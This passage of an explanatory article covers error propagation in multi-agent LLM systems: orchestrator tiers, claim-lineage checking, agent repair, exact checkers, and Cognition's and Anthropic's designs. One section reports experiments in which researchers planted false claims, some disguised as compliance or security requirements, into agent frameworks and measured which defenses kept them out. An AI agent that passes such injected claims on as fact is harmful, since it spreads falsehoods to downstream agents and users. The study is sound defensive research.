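In return for these losses, the orchestrator's context takes in fewer items. This matters because a subagent's context disappears when its work is done, while the orchestrator's lasts for the whole task, along with any error in it. If each item that enters this context is wrong with probability ε, the chance that it contains no errors is

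(1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)).

If the error rate is 2 percent per item, an orchestrator that reads 100 findings directly in a one-tier system has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.13, chance of no errors. In a two-tier system it reads only ten summaries, so the chance rises to 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82.

This calculation assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. Suppose instead that every error a subagent reads ends up in its summary. A summary is then free of errors only if all ten of its findings are correct, which has probability 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82. The chance that all ten summaries are free of errors is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.13. The extra tier does not reduce the chance of an error, because all 100 findings must still be correct.

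The benefit depends on how many errors the subagents stop. If summarizing adds no new errors, the chances for 100 findings in a two-tier system are:

| Share of errors that subagents stop | Chance of a clean orchestrator context |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| Half | 0.37 |
| 90 percent | 0.82 |
| All | 1 |

So the figure of 0.82 depends on subagents stopping nine errors out of ten. If they stop none and each summary has a 2 percent chance of adding a new error, the chance of an error-free result falls to 0.11, which is lower than with one tier.

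A subagent contains errors only if it drops them at a higher rate than correct findings, for example by comparing sources or by rerunning a failed command and reporting only the successful result. If 2 percent of its findings are wrong and it drops three quarters of them regardless of whether they are correct, fewer errors reach the orchestrator, but 2 percent of what arrives is still wrong. Separate contexts also have a drawback, because an orchestrator that reads only a confident summary of ten documents can't notice that one contradicts the rest, as an agent that read all ten might.

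In He's model, the best balance between the two effects is two tiers for 100 findings and three for 10,000, if the error rate is 2 percent. This result relies on the same assumption about summaries. If every error passes through, adding tiers only loses findings, so one tier is best by this measure. The model also treats a single wrong item as a complete failure, which the paper acknowledges is too harsh for a long context.

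A second tier can still save money. An agent rereads its context as it works, so the cost per finding rises as the context grows. The model predicts that two tiers deliver more findings than one at equal cost once a task has about 400 findings. Few tasks are that large. In 7,244 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the typical session had 22 to 40 tool results, and only 7.8 percent of sessions used a subagent.

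### Copies and subtasks

Fault-tolerant circuits also combine many unreliable inputs, but those inputs are redundant copies, like the wires in von Neumann's bundles, so adding more of them makes a majority gate more reliable. Subagents usually work on different subtasks. If ten subagents each look up the price of a different part and one gets its price wrong, the other nine have no information about that part. Each additional subtask is therefore another place where the orchestrator can receive an error.

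A designer can add redundancy by giving the same subtask to three agents, but this triples the cost and doesn't help against errors that all three share.

### Tracking claims between agents

A system can also check messages as they pass from one agent to another. Xie and colleagues, whose contagion experiments appear in an earlier section, built a program that intercepts each message, splits it into individual claims, and compares them with a lineage graph. The graph records where each claim came from, which other claims it supports or contradicts, and whether the system has confirmed it.

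A claim that follows from confirmed ones goes through. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the program holds back the whole message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a limited number of attempts, it removes any claims that still conflict and sends the rest. Claims that are neither supported nor contradicted get different treatment under three policies:

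- **Low intervention** marks them as uncertain and passes them on.
- **Balanced** verifies them only when they come from influential agents, such as those that summarize or make decisions.
- **Strict** verifies all of them by searching for evidence and asking a language model to judge it.

The team planted false claims in three agent frameworks, some stated plainly and others worded to look like compliance or security requirements. It then counted the runs that produced a usable result without the false claim:

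| Protection | Usable, uninfected results | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Lineage graph, low intervention | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Lineage graph, balanced | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Lineage graph, strict | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| Filter that judges whole messages | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

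The policy that used the fewest tokens provided most of the benefit. Strict checking added five percentage points but used 2.7 times as many tokens. The last two methods kept the false claim out of more than three quarters of the results, but usually by interrupting the work. A system that produces nothing also spreads no errors, so counting only infections would have made these methods look much better than they were.

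Detection was of little use without blocking. When the team left the checks on but turned off blocking, only 3 percent of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2 percent with no protection. The system still used nearly five times as many tokens as without protection.

The lineage graph can also preserve a mistake. If the system confirms a false claim, it lets through later messages that repeat the claim and sends back corrections. Memory admission checks that compare new records with old ones have the same weakness. In these tests, the strict policy relied on GPT-4o mini and a knowledge base that the team had built. The policy might do worse on private or disputed facts for which no such reference exists.

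The graph remains useful after an error gets through. Its links show which later claims depend on the false one, so an operator can correct those and keep the rest. A conventional program that rolls back to a recovery point has to discard everything it did after that point. The program that builds the graph can also work from old message logs, which helps investigators find the agent that introduced an error.

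### Repairing one agent

Yu and colleagues also tested whether their method for locating a faulty agent, described earlier, could guide repairs. Its false alarm rate was 5 percent, compared with 23 percent for picking the agent that had changed the most.

The team damaged six workflows by removing agents' role instructions, then let each repair method restore the original instructions of at most one agent. Accuracy was 32 percent in the healthy workflows and 17 percent in the damaged ones. Repairing the agent chosen by the team's method raised it to 31 percent, closer to the healthy level than repairing a random agent, the last agent or the agent whose output had changed most did.

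So one well-placed repair can be nearly enough if a correct version of the agent is available to restore. One was available in this experiment because the team had caused the damage itself. If an agent has misunderstood a new task, someone has to work out what its instructions should have been before repairing it.

The method can also select which agent should receive extra evidence. In workflows without planted errors, the team retrieved documents relevant to the question and gave them only to the selected agent. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over providing no documents and used 16 percent more tokens. Compared with giving the documents to every agent, it used only 55 to 60 percent as many tokens and was 4 points more accurate with the largest model. It was 2 points less accurate with the nine-billion-parameter model, and the loss was larger with the 14-billion-parameter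 model.

### Exact checkers

The checks described so far rely on a language model's judgment, which can be wrong and may share the errors of the agent it checks. Some results can be checked exactly by a program that applies fixed rules and accepts only results with a particular property. If an agent reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, a program can check this by multiplying the two numbers, regardless of how the agent found them.

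A proof checker can keep an agent's invalid mathematical proofs from reaching later stages of a pipeline. It reads a proof written in a formal language and tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. It rejects the proof if any step is invalid, however persuasive the agent's explanation. The checker shares no training data with the agent, so a misconception common to many models can't get past it. The checker could contain a bug, so designers try to keep the part that makes the final decision small.

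This difference grows when an agent can try again after a rejection. In the previous section's example, an agent was right 60 percent of the time, and 82 percent of the answers that passed a model's check were right. If each attempt is independent, retrying doesn't change that share. With an exact checker, every accepted answer is right, and the agent has a 94 percent chance of producing one within three attempts.

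On a harder problem, each attempt might have only a 1 percent chance of being right. If the same model's check still accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, 97 percent of the answers it accepts are wrong. With an exact checker, the agent needs about 100 attempts on average, but it eventually gets a right answer. An exact checker can therefore turn a very unreliable agent into a reliable source of results, although running the agent so many times may be expensive.

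An exact checker guarantees only the property it tests. Suppose a customer asks for a proof that a scheduling program never assigns two jobs to the same machine at once, and the orchestrator writes a formal statement that covers only schedules of up to 100 jobs. A valid proof of that statement will pass, though it doesn't prove what the customer asked for. Similarly, a block that holds a valid codeword for the wrong data will pass its code check. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original request.

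Software tests are exact in a narrower sense, because they show only that a program gave the expected output for the inputs tested. The program may fail on other inputs, and the expected output may be wrong. For ordinary reports, a program can confirm that a column of figures adds up or that a quoted sentence appears in its source, but not that the sentence supports the conclusion. Many subtasks, such as judging which of two suppliers is more trustworthy, have no exact check. Where one exists, it usually takes much less computation than asking another model.

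### The case for shared context

Giving agents separate contexts isolates their errors, but it can also cause new ones. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued this in the 2025 essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to a summary in *Cognition / Devin*, Yan wanted agents to share the full record of their work because a subagent may misunderstand its subtask if it receives only a short message about it.

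In an interview, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan gave the example of subagents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. If one designs the background and another the bird, each has to make many small decisions that nobody specified, such as the drawing style, and the two parts may not fit together.

Two subagents can make incompatible choices without either making a mistake. In a payment system, one might store prices in dollars and the other in cents, and both choices are reasonable until the two parts exchange a price. Re-grounding in the original task doesn't prevent this if the task doesn't specify the unit, so the second agent needs to know what the first one decided.

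The finding by Bu and colleagues that a full history passes on the fault doesn't refute this advice. Their history left out the original problem, while Yan wanted subagents to see everything the main agent had seen. Their word problems also had one correct answer and required few choices that later agents had to match, so the test could show the harm of sharing history but hardly its main benefit.

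### Anthropic's separate contexts

Anthropic published *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* in June 2025, the same month as Yan's essay. In this system, a lead agent sends subagents to explore different parts of a question. Anthropic describes search as a form of compression in which each subagent reads widely in its own context and passes only the most important information to the lead agent. It found that this works best for questions that branch in several independent directions.

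ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude* reports that a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal research tests. But the team also used far more computing. According to a passage quoted in Arize's *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, single agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. Token use explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the contexts, because a single agent with nearly four times its usual token budget might also have improved.

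The equal-budget tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues, described earlier, are a fairer comparison. In those tests, teams with an orchestrator did better when agents could look into different questions and worse when each step depended on the previous one.

### Reading and writing

LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* (2025) compared the two accounts and concluded that multi-agent systems are easier to build when they mainly read than when they mainly write. Two agents can read different documents without affecting each other, and the orchestrator can combine their findings afterward. But when agents write parts of the same program, what each agent writes limits what the others can write.

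Cognition's position has since moved in this direction. In April 2026, Yan wrote on the company's blog that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now works, in which several agents contribute ideas while "writes stay single-threaded", meaning only one agent at a time makes changes. Cognition had already released a version of Devin that delegates large tasks to other copies of itself. According to Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), each copy works on its own virtual machine and tests its changes before reporting back, and a coordinator resolves any conflicts. The separate machines keep agents from overwriting each other's files, but two agents can still make incompatible choices that the coordinator has to notice.

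Agents should work in separate contexts when none of them needs another's decisions to produce correct output. For example, subagents comparing the published prices of 20 suppliers need the same definition of a price and little else. Separate contexts suit this task, and they keep a misreading of one price list from influencing how agents read the other 19. But a program that uses a database has to match choices made while designing the database. One agent should usually build both, or a second agent should receive the first one's decisions along with the original request.

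Many tasks need both arrangements. Several agents can search a large codebase separately for the cause of a bug, and one agent can then write the fix. That agent sees how its changes fit together, but its work still needs tests or a review to catch its mistakes. According to ZenML's *Multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*, Cognition's separate reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each proposed code change, and 58 percent of those bugs are severe.
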